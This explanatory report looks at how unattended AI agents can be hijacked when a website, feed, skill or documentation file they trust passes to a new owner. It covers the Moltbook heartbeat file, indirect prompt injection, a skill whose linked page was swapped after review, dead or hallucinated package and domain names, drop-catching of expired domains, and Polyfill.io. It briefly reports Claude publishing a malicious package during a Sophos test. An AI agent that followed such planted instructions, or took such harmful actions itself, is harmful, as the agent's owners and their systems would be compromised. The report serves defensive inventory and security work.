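# When a website or feed that an unattended AI agent follows passes to a new owner

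## What an unattended agent relies on when it trusts an address

An unattended agent is an AI system that acts through tools on a schedule or trigger, with no person reviewing each step. Many such agents repeatedly visit the same web page, feed, shared document or mailbox (a monitored source), which they find by its address. An address often stays in use after its owner gives up or loses control of it. A domain name can lapse and be bought by someone else, a company can sell its site, and an intruder can take over the account that publishes it. After any such change of control, a different party decides what the source contains. The agent's setup doesn't change, and its next visit works just like the previous one.

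### The Moltbook heartbeat file

The best-documented example of an agent trusting an address is Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in late January 2026 and on which only AI agents are supposed to post. It grew up around OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate its owner's computer, files and messaging accounts. To join, an owner sent the agent a link to a setup file on the site, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on 30 January in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026). Part of the file downloaded copies of four files to the owner's machine, where they would stay unchanged. Another part had the agent add an entry to its list of periodic tasks, telling it to fetch the heartbeat file from the site "and follow it" if at least four hours had passed since the last check. Such an entry is a standing instruction,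 an order in the agent's own setup to keep reading a source and, here, to do what it says. The agent was therefore to follow the live file, even if it differed from the saved copy. Willison wrote that users had better hope the site's owner "never rug pulls or has their site compromised" (a rug pull is a sudden betrayal by the people behind a project).

The compromise came first. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) dates a security breach to 31 January, the day after the warning, and the restart to 3 February. It is hard to tell whether anyone changed the heartbeat file in those days. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compares 41 archived copies of the site's three instruction files, and the only change it dates to 31 January is a limit on comments. But only 12 of the copies, spread over five weeks, are of the heartbeat file, so a brief change could have been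 made and reversed between two copies.

The same comparison shows how much the file's publisher could decide without asking the people who ran the agents. On 5 February the interval between visits went from four hours to 30 minutes. Around 1 March Moltbook replaced the eight-step checklist with a four-step one that warned against posting merely because time had passed, and posts per day fell from 33,868 to 17,616. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall to the new wording, though I would not rely on the exact figure.

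The data cover only four days after the change, and the week before it was abnormally busy. Posts had already jumped from 12,176 a day to 31,629 after an earlier revision on 25 February.

Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed sum and hiring its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The founders were due to start at Meta on 16 March, after the deal closed, as The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reported. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* added that existing customers could stay on temporarily. The site kept its address after the sale and was still running in late 2026.

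Digital Today reported that new terms of service arrived within days and made users fully responsible for what their agents do. On 17 March, *Meta Acquires Moltbook* (2026) reproduced an X post saying that Meta had also cancelled every API key (the credential with which an agent identifies itself to the site), and that owners had to accept the new terms and pass a human check to get another. A single post is weak evidence, but a public log of one agent from 29 April is consistent with it. The agent fetched Moltbook's instructions on schedule and read the feed, while the site refused its posts until its owner verified an email address and an X account. The new checks identified the agents to the site but gave the agents no way to verify who was now writing the instructions.

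In *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) recorded the site's posts from 27 January to 14 April and found no detectable break in posting volume around 10 March. Their coverage in those weeks was close to complete, so the agents evidently did not leave in large numbers when the sale became public. The last archived copy of the heartbeat file that Zerhoudi and colleagues used dates from 5 March, and Gautam and colleagues collected posts and comments, not instruction files, so neither project can settle whether Meta reworded the file.

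### The agent's loop

A timer starts each cycle of an unattended agent's work. OpenClaw's built-in scheduler, the Heartbeat, fires every 30 minutes by default and works through a checklist. Owners can also use cron jobs, the timed commands of Unix-like systems. The Moltbook agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran every 20 minutes, which came to about 400 sessions per agent in a week, more than most owners would read.

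To fetch the content, the agent's software then looks up the address, connects to whichever server the name points to at that moment, and receives some text. In an ordinary fetch, the software does not check whether the same party answered last time.

The software then places the text in the model's context window, the body of text the model works from during a session. The context window also contains the owner's material. In OpenClaw, this material comes from the wording of the scheduled task and from plain-text configuration files such as SOUL.md and USER.md, which *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes.

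The model responds to this mixture with either an answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs a command, sends a message or changes a file, for example, with whatever permissions the owner has granted. The result goes back into the context and the model decides again, often many times before the session ends. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, by the security company Irregular, criticises OpenClaw for having no layer that separates the owner's prompts from malicious instructions picked up outside.

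The agent also relies on its own memory. After a Moltbook visit it records the time to know when to return, and it may keep notes for later sessions in a file called MEMORY.md. It can also edit its own checklist. Irregular warns that an agent could copy a malicious post into that checklist and then treat the text as the owner's wish at every later heartbeat. The article describes this as a possibility the design allows and gives no case of it happening. The risk matters when a source changes hands because blocking the source does not remove what the agent has already written down.

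OpenClaw, which had over 114,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub two months after its release, is one of several products that work this way. OpenAI added scheduled tasks to ChatGPT in January 2025, Google gave its Gemini assistant scheduled actions that June, and Anthropic brought recurring tasks to Cowork, its desktop agent, in February 2026. These products differ considerably in what they let a model do unasked, but they all run tasks on a timer, so nobody is likely to be watching when a familiar address returns something new.

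### What stands behind an address

Several parties have to cooperate before an address returns a page, and any of them can change while the address stays the same.

| Layer | What it controls | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Registrant: the person or organisation that currently holds the domain name | Whether to keep, sell or redirect the name | The registrant sells the name, or lets it lapse and someone else registers it |
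| Registrar: the company through which the registrant holds the name | Access to the name's settings | The registrant moves to another company, or an outsider gets into the account |
| Name servers: the machines that translate the name into a server's numeric address | Which server a visitor reaches | Someone edits the entry, or the registrant switches provider |
| Hosting: the server or cloud service that delivers the page | Which files go out | The site moves, or its owner gives up the hosting and leaves the old entry in place |
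| Publishing account: the login that writes the page or feed | The words themselves | A buyer, a new employee or an intruder takes over the login |

For a shared document or a newsletter on a large platform, the upper layers belong to the platform and seldom matter. Almost all control comes from the publishing account. A company sale can be even harder to notice. The buyer acquires the firm that holds the name and gets the final say, but the same staff may go on editing the same files on the same servers, and every row of the table can stay the same.

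The browser padlock does not fill this gap. It indicates an encrypted connection backed by a certificate, which is a statement signed by an organisation that browsers trust. For the most common kind of certificate, the issuer checks only that the applicant controls the domain name. When an agent connects, its software normally verifies that the certificate is valid for that name and that the server holds the matching secret key. These checks protect well against someone who intercepts the traffic or imitates the site from elsewhere.

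HTTPS does not protect against a change of owner, because the new owner controls the domain name and can get a valid certificate for it. The certificate shows that its holder controlled the name when the issuer last checked, but not that the same party controlled it a year earlier. An agent that accepts a source because the connection is secure has therefore confirmed the name without learning whether the publisher has changed. Public records of certificates can help to date a change.

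### Data and direction

The effect of a change of control depends partly on what the agent uses the source for. Some sources supply data, such as a price, a weather forecast or a list of new papers. If a stranger takes one over, the obvious danger is false information, which can be serious when the agent buys or publishes things based on it. The agent reads other sources to find out what to do, so whoever publishes them partly controls the agent.

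Under the standard setup, Moltbook supplied both an agent's checklist and the posts it read. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* instead gave all its agents a checklist file written by the researchers. The agents still called Moltbook for notifications and replied to comments, but the file set the order of their work. A new owner of the site could have changed what those agents read but could not have directly rewritten their routine.

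"Directly" is an important qualification because the line between data and instructions is much weaker in a language model than in ordinary software. A conventional program that expects a temperature can reject anything that is not a number. A language model receives the owner's instructions and the fetched page as text in the same context, and must distinguish them by wording and position. Developers label outside content and train models to give it less authority. This helps, but the resulting separation is learned and can fail, unlike a fixed boundary in a conventional program. In January 2026, Willison judged that the latest models had become better at refusing malicious instructions but were still far from guaranteed safe.

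When a language model treats text in outside content as an instruction to itself, the failure is called indirect prompt injection. Willison coined "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which an attacker, without ever talking to the model, leaves text where the model will later read it.

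Gautam and colleagues searched 2.6 million Moltbook posts for 11 patterns typical of injection attempts and flagged 9,247 (0.35%), from 1,746 agents. They did not measure how accurate the patterns were. The patterns could also match posts that merely discuss injection, and a flag does not mean that an attack succeeded. Still, the count shows that a source meant for reading can regularly contain text that looks like instructions.

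The heartbeat file is in some ways a worse case. The agent's owner had already set it up to follow whatever the file contained, so the publisher did not need to trick the model into following an instruction. The *Molt Skills* listing on ClawHub, the public registry of OpenClaw add-ons, carries an automated warning that the add-on creates a persistent, recurring routine that follows remote instructions. A filter that looks for instructions in outside text would be of little use, because the file consisted of instructions even when it was harmless. After a hostile change of control, the agent could carry out the new publisher's instructions while still doing what its owner had asked.

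## Listing every source the agent depends on

An agent's owner can watch a source for a change of control only after learning that the agent uses it. The agent's setup lists only some of its sources. An agent with five addresses in its setup may also open pages that those five link to, install software that they mention, and search the web when it gets stuck. Anyone who gains control of one of these sources can put text in front of the agent.

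The agent's owner first lists the addresses that a person typed into the setup, then adds those found in installed skills, documentation files and search results, and finally those in redirects, allowlists and the agent's own memory. The owner then compares the list with a log of what the agent contacted.

### What to record

Each entry needs the exact address, the route by which the agent gets there, and the name of the person or organisation the agent's owner trusts. Naming "the central bank's statistics office" rather than "the exchange-rate site" gives a later reviewer something to check.

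Each entry then gives the agent's purpose for reading the source. If an entry lists a page as a source of weather data, a reviewer who finds instructions on it will know that something is wrong.

Two useful dates to record for each source are the day the agent's owner began to rely on it and the day a person last looked at its content. If the domain's public registration date is later than the first of these, the earlier registration probably lapsed and someone registered the domain again.

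The last item in each entry is what the agent may do with the source's content. The agent may only quote the content or use a number from it in a calculation. It may also change files or send messages in response to the content, follow it as an instruction, or install and run software from it. The agent's owner should use this item to decide which entries to examine first.

### The setup and the files around it

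The agent's owner lists every web address, feed, shared document and mailbox named in the wording of each scheduled task, the configuration files and the periodic checklist. The list also includes connections to outside services, including servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents tools and data. It also includes the names of software packages that the agent installs or updates. A package name works much like a web address, because a public registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python) matches it to whichever account holds it.

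Some agents also read instruction files that are not listed in their setup. Coding agents commonly look for a file called AGENTS.md in the folder where they start work. On 22 October 2026 the company Forever Security reported finding one in a customer's Downloads folder, with an instruction to install a known malicious package. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), the company stopped the agent before any code ran but could not work out how the file got there. In the company's tests, similar files hijacked OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The list of sources should therefore include every folder where an agent starts work, along with who can write to it.

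### Skills, and the gap between review and use

A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an owner installs to teach an agent a task. Snyk, a security company, points out that an OpenClaw skill gets the agent's full permissions, which cover the command line, files, stored credentials, messaging accounts and a memory that lasts between sessions. If the skill sends the agent to an outside page, whoever publishes that page can influence an agent that has those permissions.

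AIR Security, another security company, reported an experiment on this in June 2026. It wrote a skill for building landing pages with Google's Stitch design tool and submitted it to a GitHub collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so the skill appeared under the collection's star count. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

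The skill itself contained nothing harmful. It directed the agent to install a software kit by following the documentation at a link that AIR controlled. At first, the link led to Google's real documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link with one that had the agent download and run a script. The script collected only the user's email address.

Every scanner AIR tried had marked the skill as safe, The Next Web reported in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. They included tools from Cisco and NVIDIA and, according to The Hacker News (2026), the ones built into the skill registry skills.sh. These scanners examined the skill's definition file and whatever came with it, but not the page the agent would later fetch. A scanner that opened the link on the day of the review would have found Google's documentation. Programmers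 call this a "time of check to time of use" error, in which the reviewer approves one version, the agent later fetches another, and nobody compares the two.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. That figure comes only from AIR, which was about to launch its own skill marketplace and promoted it in the same write-up. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* that by September the company had $50 million in funding and was selling a firewall for agents.

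There is better evidence for the weakness than for the number. Three weeks before AIR's report, the security firm Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners built into the major registries. The Next Web also mentions a comparison in which seven scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined flags. Anthropic warns in its documentation that skills that fetch content from outside addresses are risky because the content can change after someone has vetted it.

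The agent's owner opens every file in a skill and lists each link, package name and download command as a separate entry. Downloads from unknown domains deserve attention first, since *Technical Report* (2026), which categorizes the risks of skills, rates them as critical. The owner then opens each linked page and lists anything the agent would fetch or install by following its instructions. Because this chain can get very long, a workable rule is to follow only the links the agent is instructed to open and leave out those offered as further reading.

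The list includes each clean scan with its date, because the result applies only to the package as it was that day. Unless the agent uses a pinned version, the owner should repeat the scan when anything changes.

### Documentation files

Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which gives language models a short map of the site. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed the format in September 2024. A longer version is called llms-full.txt. Software companies often put installation instructions in these files, so an agent may take a package name or an address from one and act on it.

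In the summer of 2026, researchers at an Israeli start-up looked for mistakes in such files by scanning 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 files. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that 120 of these, each on a different site, pointed to at least one package or domain name that nobody had registered.

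The researchers then registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when a machine installed them. Within an hour they had a response from a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more followed, some from other Fortune 500 companies and some from start-ups. The packages also recorded which programs had launched the installation. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) lists Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes among them.

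Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* identifies the start-up as Pandex and gives somewhat different figures: 8,565 files, 237 bad references and a first response after four minutes. The two file counts differ in only one digit, so one is probably a misprint. The other figures may not conflict, since 120 files can hold 237 references and the first response overall may not have come from a Fortune 500 company.

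Counts of this kind need care because automatic scanners also install new packages. Sophos describes an incident in which Claude, during a test, found a document that named an unpublished Python package, then published a malicious package under that name on the real registry. Fifteen outside systems downloaded it in about an hour, including a security company's scanner. Pandex's record of the launching programs largely resolves this problem, but it doesn't show where the agents found the names. An agent could have read the same wrong name elsewhere in the vendor's documentation, or made it up. The study is therefore stronger evidence that agents install such packages than that llms.txt files led them to do so.

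These files may also rarely be read. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) cites a study of 137,210 domains by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, in which 97% of the llms.txt files received no requests. Common Crawl, which maintains a public archive of the web, examined 584,107 of the files itself. Its search for the most serious kind of prompt injection flagged ten files. Four contained genuine injections, all of which looked like deliberate demonstrations or jokes by technical people.

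Those counts are lower bounds because Common Crawl matched only fixed wording. It also did not test for dead references, so its results neither confirm nor contradict Pandex's.

Two of Common Crawl's other findings matter more for an inventory. About 2.5% of the files, nearly 15,000, only advertised that their domain was for sale. 45% mentioned MCP, nearly always because the site builder Wix inserts a line that points agents to one of its services. An agent that opens such a file to learn about a site can also find another service to call.

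Publishers may not notice if someone alters the file. The trade publication webhosting.today (2026) looked at 736 hosting and infrastructure companies, found the file at 110 of them, and concluded that none had a control that would detect a change.

Pandex's figures imply that about 1.9% of the scanned domains had at least one dead reference. If that rate held and the errors were independent, an agent that relies on documentation from 20 such companies would have about a one in three chance of meeting a dead reference. Tom's Hardware reports that Pandex also found one name that someone had already claimed and used for real malware. The owner should therefore list the packages and outside domains that a documentation file names, and check that each exists and belongs to the party the vendor meant. The owner should report any name that fails the check to the vendor, and the agent should not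 install from it until the vendor corrects it.

### Search results

An agent that can search the web has no fixed list of sources. A site's pages can keep their place in search results after its owner lets the domain lapse, so a new registrant may receive visitors without earning a ranking.

AIR searched for such names in October 2026. It ran about 2,000 queries of the kind that AI assistants make, examined about 6,500 sites, and found 36 unregistered domains (roughly 0.6% of the sites) that the search engine still returned. AIR described how an attacker might use these domains, but Antipov (2026), in *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* ("The domain has died, but the search engine remembers it"), stresses that AIR offered no evidence of mass attacks through them.

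The result may be only a distorted answer, but Antipov notes that an attacker's code could run on the machine if the agent has a command line. In the setup AIR studied, Claude receives a list of results and can then fetch a page, which a language model summarises before the text reaches the agent. Malicious instructions could remain in the summary and look like ordinary help. AIR also found sites that showed bots one page and ordinary browsers another, so the agent's owner may see a harmless version when opening a suspicious result by hand.

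On 23 November AIR published a larger test, the WebSec Benchmark, of eight companies that sell web search for use by software: Firecrawl, Tavily, Perplexity, Parallel, Exa, Nimble, Brave and You.com. AIR sent them 4,719 queries about ordinary programming problems and checked more than 282,000 results. Faisal (2026), in *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds*, reports 1,026 exposures to malicious or risky content. In 534 searches, or 1.4% of the total if each service received every query, the results included content already known to be malicious. Every service returned some such content, at rates from 0.8% to 2.2% of searches.

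The rates may not carry over to other agents. AIR began with 8,684 recorded sessions of coding agents, chose the 850 with the most searching, and wrote 50 plausible queries for each. The queries were therefore modelled on real sessions that were unusually heavy on search. AIR has not released the queries or the scanner it used to determine what counted as malicious, so outsiders cannot check the verdicts. Re-registered domains that still rank are one of the six kinds of attack in the benchmark, but Faisal gives no separate count for them, so it is unknown how much of the problem comes from changes of control.

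The figures in AIR's three studies all come from a company that sells protection against the problem it measured. Academic work gives some independent support for the broader concern. *SafeSearch* (2025) tested search agents built on 15 language models in 300 cases, with an unreliable page placed among the real results. It found substantial weaknesses, though those models are now more than a year old.

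The inventory has one entry for search, which names the service, the tasks that lead the agent to search, and what the agent may do with the results. The agent's owner can then check the logs for domains that recur. If the agent opens the same site every week through a search engine, it depends on that site as much as on one named in its setup, and the site should have its own entry.

### Names that lapsed and names that never existed

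The Pandex references included both domains that had expired and names that nobody had ever registered. The two need different treatment.

When a domain name lapses and a stranger registers it, other sites may still link to it, and people and programs may go on trusting it. Researchers call this residual trust. ThaiCERT's *Threat Actors Found Buying Expired Domains to Use as Infrastructure for Cyberattacks* (2026) puts previously used names at 20% of new registrations in the first half of 2026, or about 65,000 a day, though many buyers probably had ordinary reasons. The agent's owner can list a domain name while its original publisher still holds it, and watch its expiry date.

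A name that nobody has ever registered has no earlier publisher, no expiry date and no old copy of the page to compare with. A documentation writer can introduce such a name by making a typo or by naming a package that the company never releases, and language models also make up names.

Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting* reports the largest count of invented domains. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products against this threat. It wrote 685,339 prompts about the services of 913 brands and gave them to two small, cheap models released in April and June 2025, at three settings for how varied the answers are. The models produced 2.1 million links, of which 809,455 pointed to domains that did not exist. According to Forkast, the researchers merged variants of these and were left with about 250,000 separate domains.

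So more than a third of the links were fictitious, but that is not the rate in everyday use, because Unit 42 designed its prompts around known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes an earlier, much smaller test that asked in ordinary wording where to log in to 50 brands. Of the 131 hostnames in the answers, 34% did not belong to the brand. Nearly 30% were unregistered, parked or inactive, and another 5% led to unrelated businesses. Netcraft sells protection against phishing too, and neither test covers the models of late 2026.

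Unit 42 also reports that attackers registered some of the invented names 18 to 51 days after its own system had predicted them. SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) mentions two, one resembling a national postal service and the other a bank. These registrations show that the danger is real, since an agent that follows the link is equally exposed however the attackers chose the name. The registrations are weaker evidence that the attackers got the names from a model, because criminals have long registered addresses that look like a well-known brand's, and a person and a model can both come up with the same obvious name.

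Placeholder domains can also cause trouble. Writers of instructions often use a made-up domain to show where the reader's own address should go. A few names, such as example.com, are permanently reserved for this, but anyone can buy many other plausible ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, describes a September 2026 report by the security company Manifold Security about placeholder domains that led to scam pages. The domains appeared in 349 agent skills and 359,000 files on GitHub. Manifold observed the redirects on macOS, and they were cloaked so that only some visitors saw them.

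Those totals come from Manifold alone and count mentions, not visits. Many of the files probably never cause an agent to open the address. Still, the agent's owner can quickly search installed skills for placeholder names and replace them with reserved ones.

Invented names are harder to list because a model may produce one for the first time in the middle of a run, after the list has been made. The owner instead needs a rule that applies when a name is used. An unattended agent should not fetch or install from a name the model supplied itself unless the name is already in the inventory or a separate check has traced it to the right publisher.

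### Redirects, allowlists and memory

A server can answer a request by sending the visitor to another address, and most fetching software follows such a redirect automatically. The agent's owner should request each listed address and write down every address in the chain of redirects, including any link-shortening service. Whoever controls an address in the middle can send the agent somewhere else, even if trustworthy people control the first address and the intended destination.

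An allowlist is a list of addresses that a system may read from or send to. It often contains entries that someone added to get a task working and then forgot. These entries matter even if the agent never visits them in normal operation, because hostile text from another source could direct the agent to them and the allowlist would permit the connection.

Entries that cover every subdomain of a company need extra scrutiny. One of those subdomains may have a dangling record, a domain name system record that still points to hosting the company has given up, and a stranger may be able to take over that hosting. The owner should narrow such entries to the addresses the agent needs and delete any that have no current purpose.

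The agent's owner searches its memory last, checking the notes and the checklist for web addresses, package names and phrases such as "always check". It helps to find out in which session the agent wrote each entry and what it had been reading at the time. If nobody can explain an entry, it should be removed until someone has reviewed it.

### Comparing the list with the logs

Agents do not always go where their instructions suggest, so the finished list should be checked against the sites they actually contact. An article on CircleID, a site for internet infrastructure specialists, recommends using logs of domain name lookups for this, since they show the names an agent's machine tries to reach before it exchanges any content. The log should cover a full cycle of the agent's work, because a week of records can miss a task that runs once a month.

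Lookup logs record domain names but not pages, so a visit to a trusted project on GitHub looks the same as a visit to a stranger's. If the AI provider runs the searches and fetches pages on its own servers, the log kept by the agent's owner shows only the provider's domain name. The record of the agent's tool calls usually fills both gaps because it contains the full addresses the agent requested. The owner should add any address that appears in a log but not in the inventory, and find out how the agent came to it.

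### A sample inventory

In this invented example, a small online shop runs an agent every night to update prices, draft replies to customers and keep its payment software current. The first five rows of the table are the sources listed in the agent's setup.

| Source | How the agent reaches it | Trusted party and purpose | Trusted since | What the agent may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Price feed | Setup | Wholesaler; current prices | March 2025 | Change shop prices |
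| 2. Exchange-rate page | Setup | Central bank; daily rate | March 2025 | Calculate |
| 3. Shared task document | Setup | Shop owner and two employees; instructions | June 2025 | Follow instructions |
| 4. Customer mailbox | Setup | Anyone who writes; questions about orders | June 2025 | Draft replies |
| 5. Payment documentation | Setup | Payment company; update instructions | January 2026 | Run commands |
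| 6. llms.txt file | Link from source 5 | Payment company; installation steps | January 2026 | Run commands |
| 7. Software package | Named in source 6 | Unknown | Unknown | Install and run |
| 8. Spreadsheet skill | Installed by an employee | Its author, an individual; formatting reports | April 2026 | Run commands |
| 9. Setup page | Link in source 8 | Unknown | Unknown | Follow instructions |
| 10. Link shortener | Redirect on the way to source 1 | Shortening service; forwarding | March 2025 | Go wherever it points |
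| 11. Former supplier's site | Allowlist | Nobody; the contract ended in 2025 | No longer trusted | Read, if something sends it there |
| 12. Blog on customs codes | The agent's memory | Unknown; the agent found it by searching | August 2026 | Fill in customs forms |
| 13. Search results | Search tool | Search company, and whoever ranks; error messages | January 2026 | Run commands |

The list has grown from five sources to twelve named ones and a search entry with no fixed limit. In three rows, the owner cannot say who the trusted party is. Two of these, the software package and the setup page, let a stranger decide what runs on the shop's computer, so the owner deals with them first. The owner asks the payment company whether the package is theirs and switches off the spreadsheet skill until someone has read its setup page.

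Some of the other repairs take minutes. The owner deletes the former supplier from the allowlist and replaces the shortened link with the wholesaler's direct address. A customs form needs an official source, so although the customs blog may be good, the owner removes the note and adds the customs authority's page to the setup.

The search entry is harder to fix. The agent uses search to solve error messages and may then run whatever commands it finds, so any site in the results could get a command run on the shop's computer. A better list won't prevent this, so the owner has to either remove the agent's permission to run those commands unattended or have a person approve them.

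The list needs reviewing whenever somebody adds a skill, changes a task or connects a new service. The agent's memory needs checking more often, because the agent can add an address there on any night without anyone changing the setup.

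## How a domain or feed passes to someone else

Some ways a source can change hands give more warning than others. An expired domain name usually stops working for weeks before a stranger can use it, but a sale or a stolen password may cause no interruption.

### Expiry

Registrants pay for domain names by the year. For generic endings such as .com and .org, the rules on missed renewals come largely from ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system. ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires the registrar to send two reminders before the expiry date and another within five days after it. These reminders can still fail to reach the registrant, especially if they are sent to an address on the expiring domain.

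On the expiry date, the registry (the organisation that runs the ending, such as Verisign for .com) renews the name automatically and gives the registrar up to 45 days to cancel without paying. If the registrant does not pay, the registrar normally deletes the registration near the end of that period. For the next 30 days, called the redemption period, only the old registrant can restore the name, usually for a higher fee. The name then spends five days in pending deletion, when nobody can recover it, before becoming available to whoever registers it first.

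The online shop's agent reads the wholesaler's price feed every night. Suppose the wholesaler forgets to renew its .com name, which expires on 1 March 2027, and the registrar waits the full 45 days.

| Date | What happens to the name | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The registration expires and the renewal grace period begins | Often the usual prices, until the registrar takes the site offline |
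| 7 April at the latest | The registrar cuts the name off from the wholesaler's server, as ICANN requires for at least the last eight days before deletion | An error, or a notice that the domain has expired |
| 15 April | The registrar deletes the registration and redemption begins | A failed lookup |
| 15 May | Pending deletion begins | A failed lookup |
| 20 May | The registry releases the name | Whatever a new registrant publishes, possibly that same night |

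The agent would go about six weeks without prices, which is ample warning if somebody hears about the failures. If the agent treats each failure as temporary and retries the next night, it will read the new registrant's file as soon as there is one.

Failures can go unnoticed for years. Infoblox's *Drop Something?* (2026) describes a domain that delivered files for a marketing service. It expired after a larger company bought the start-up behind it, but major media sites kept requesting files from it and got no response for years. In February 2026 a criminal group registered the name and began sending the sites' visitors to malware. Infoblox, which sells security for domain name lookups, also lost a domain of its own after missing a few emails. The new owner wanted $40,000 for it, and Infoblox declined.

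The timetable can also be shorter. ICANN lets a registrar delete a name at any time after expiry, so the wholesaler's name could become available after 35 days, on 5 April. Country-code endings follow their own rules. DNSimple's *Domain Expiration Reference* warns that names under endings such as .uk and .io may have different grace periods or none, and that some registries delete names immediately.

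### Auctions before deletion

Many registrars try to sell a customer's expired name before they have to delete it. If someone buys it, the registrar replaces the old registrant's details with the buyer's and keeps the rest of the registration, including the original creation date. The previous owner takes no part in the sale and receives none of the money.

*Game of Registrars* (Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues, 2017) reports that GoDaddy, a large registrar, then put names up for auction from the 26th day after expiry, which would be 27 March for the wholesaler. Hostinger holds a final auction on days 37 to 41, and the old registrant loses the right to renew once a purchase is pending. On Hostinger's schedule, a stranger could have the name by 11 April, well before the release date in the table.

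The agent would also see a shorter gap. ICANN's eight-day interruption applies to registrations that end in deletion, so an auctioned name might be offline for only a few days. When it comes back, its public record still shows the original creation date, so a check that only looks for a recent creation date would miss the new owner.

Most names that registrars put up for auction do not sell. Lauinger and colleagues followed the lists of four auction services for four weeks in 2016 and found 1.2 million .com names. About 6% of these stayed registered, but some of those were probably last-minute renewals by the old owner, which the researchers could not tell apart from sales.

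Still, the route is fairly common. About 70,600 .com names on the auction lists survived in this way. Of the .com names deleted over the same four weeks, buyers had re-registered 334,300 by the end of the study in December. Roughly one in six of the names that someone acquired after expiry therefore kept its old creation date. This proportion is approximate because the lists did not cover every auction.

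### How often strangers take expired names

Specialised companies called drop-catch services compete to register names the moment they are released. In the 2016 data, 10.1% of deleted .com names were re-registered the same day, and it took about another month for the next 5% to be re-registered. For .org, more than half of the same-day re-registrations came within 30 seconds. Lauinger, Buyukkayhan and colleagues measured the delay more precisely in a 2018 follow-up, *From Deletion to Re-Registration*, and found that 9.5% of deleted names were re-registered with a delay of zero seconds.

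Buyers register deleted domain names sooner when the names still receive visitors. On the first day, they took over 80% of the deleted .com names with more than 100,000 reported visitors, but only 5% of those with fewer than 1,000. Some of these traffic figures come from domain lookups, so programs that keep polling an abandoned name can make it look slightly more valuable.

According to Infoblox's count from August 2026, the most recent available, people re-register roughly 65,000 lapsed domain names each day, about 50,400 of them with generic endings. Re-registrations made up 24.5% of new .com names and close to 30% of new .net names.

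These numbers do not show that the practice has grown since 2016, because Infoblox counts any name it has seen before, even one that lapsed years ago, while the 2016 study followed names for a few months. Infoblox also leaves out names sold before deletion, so its figure understates how many expired names get new owners.

Most buyers probably want advertising income or a resale. When Lauinger and colleagues looked at 50 caught names six months later, 23 were parked (showing only adverts or a for-sale notice), nine advertised online casinos and one was malicious. Malicious use may have become more common since then. In December 2025 Krebs on Security reported on a study under the headline that most parked domains now serve malicious content. But the study also covered parked misspellings of popular sites, so it does not give a rate for expired names alone.

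Some buyers cloak their sites, like those that AIR found in search results. Infoblox's *Dropcatch Scavengers* (2026) describes a group that buys lapsed domains from which hacked websites still load scripts. Its servers return the altered script only to requests for the exact address left in those websites, and a harmless library to all others. The group targets people who click on adverts, and most of its domains once belonged to other criminals. An agent's owner who checked only the home page could likewise miss what the agent receives from an old address deeper in the site.

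### Sale

A working site can change owners without interruption, as Moltbook did, so a program that polls it detects nothing unusual. The domain also keeps its creation date.

Polyfill.io, a service that supplied websites with a script to make older browsers handle newer features, passed to a new owner in 2024. Visitors' browsers fetched the script directly from polyfill.io rather than from a copy on each site, so whoever controlled that domain could run code on every site that used the script.

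According to CNCF TAG Security's *Polyfill.io Infrastructure Takeover Leading to Malware Distribution*, a Chinese company acquired the polyfill.io domain and the project's GitHub account in February 2024. Andrew Betts, who had created the service, told websites to remove it at once. Willison (2024) noted that Betts had never owned the domain and had no influence over its sale. So even before the sale, site owners who trusted Betts were relying on someone who could not control what the domain delivered.

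In June the security firm Sansec saw the service delivering malware. The US Treasury, which later imposed sanctions on the buyer, Funnull, found that the company had altered the code to redirect visitors from legitimate websites to scam and gambling sites, some of them linked to Chinese criminal money laundering. Sansec's discovery came about four months after the sale, and the harmful code may have gone unnoticed for part of that time.

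The change was hard to notice because the service built a new script for each request, based on details the visitor's browser sent. The Western Australian government's advisory *JavaScript Polyfill Supply Chain Attack* (WA SOC, 2024) warned that this made several kinds of attack likely. The redirect that researchers captured affected only mobile devices. Willison mentions the usual protection against a changed script, having the browser reject any file that does not match a fingerprint recorded earlier, but a single fingerprint does not suit a service whose output is meant to vary.

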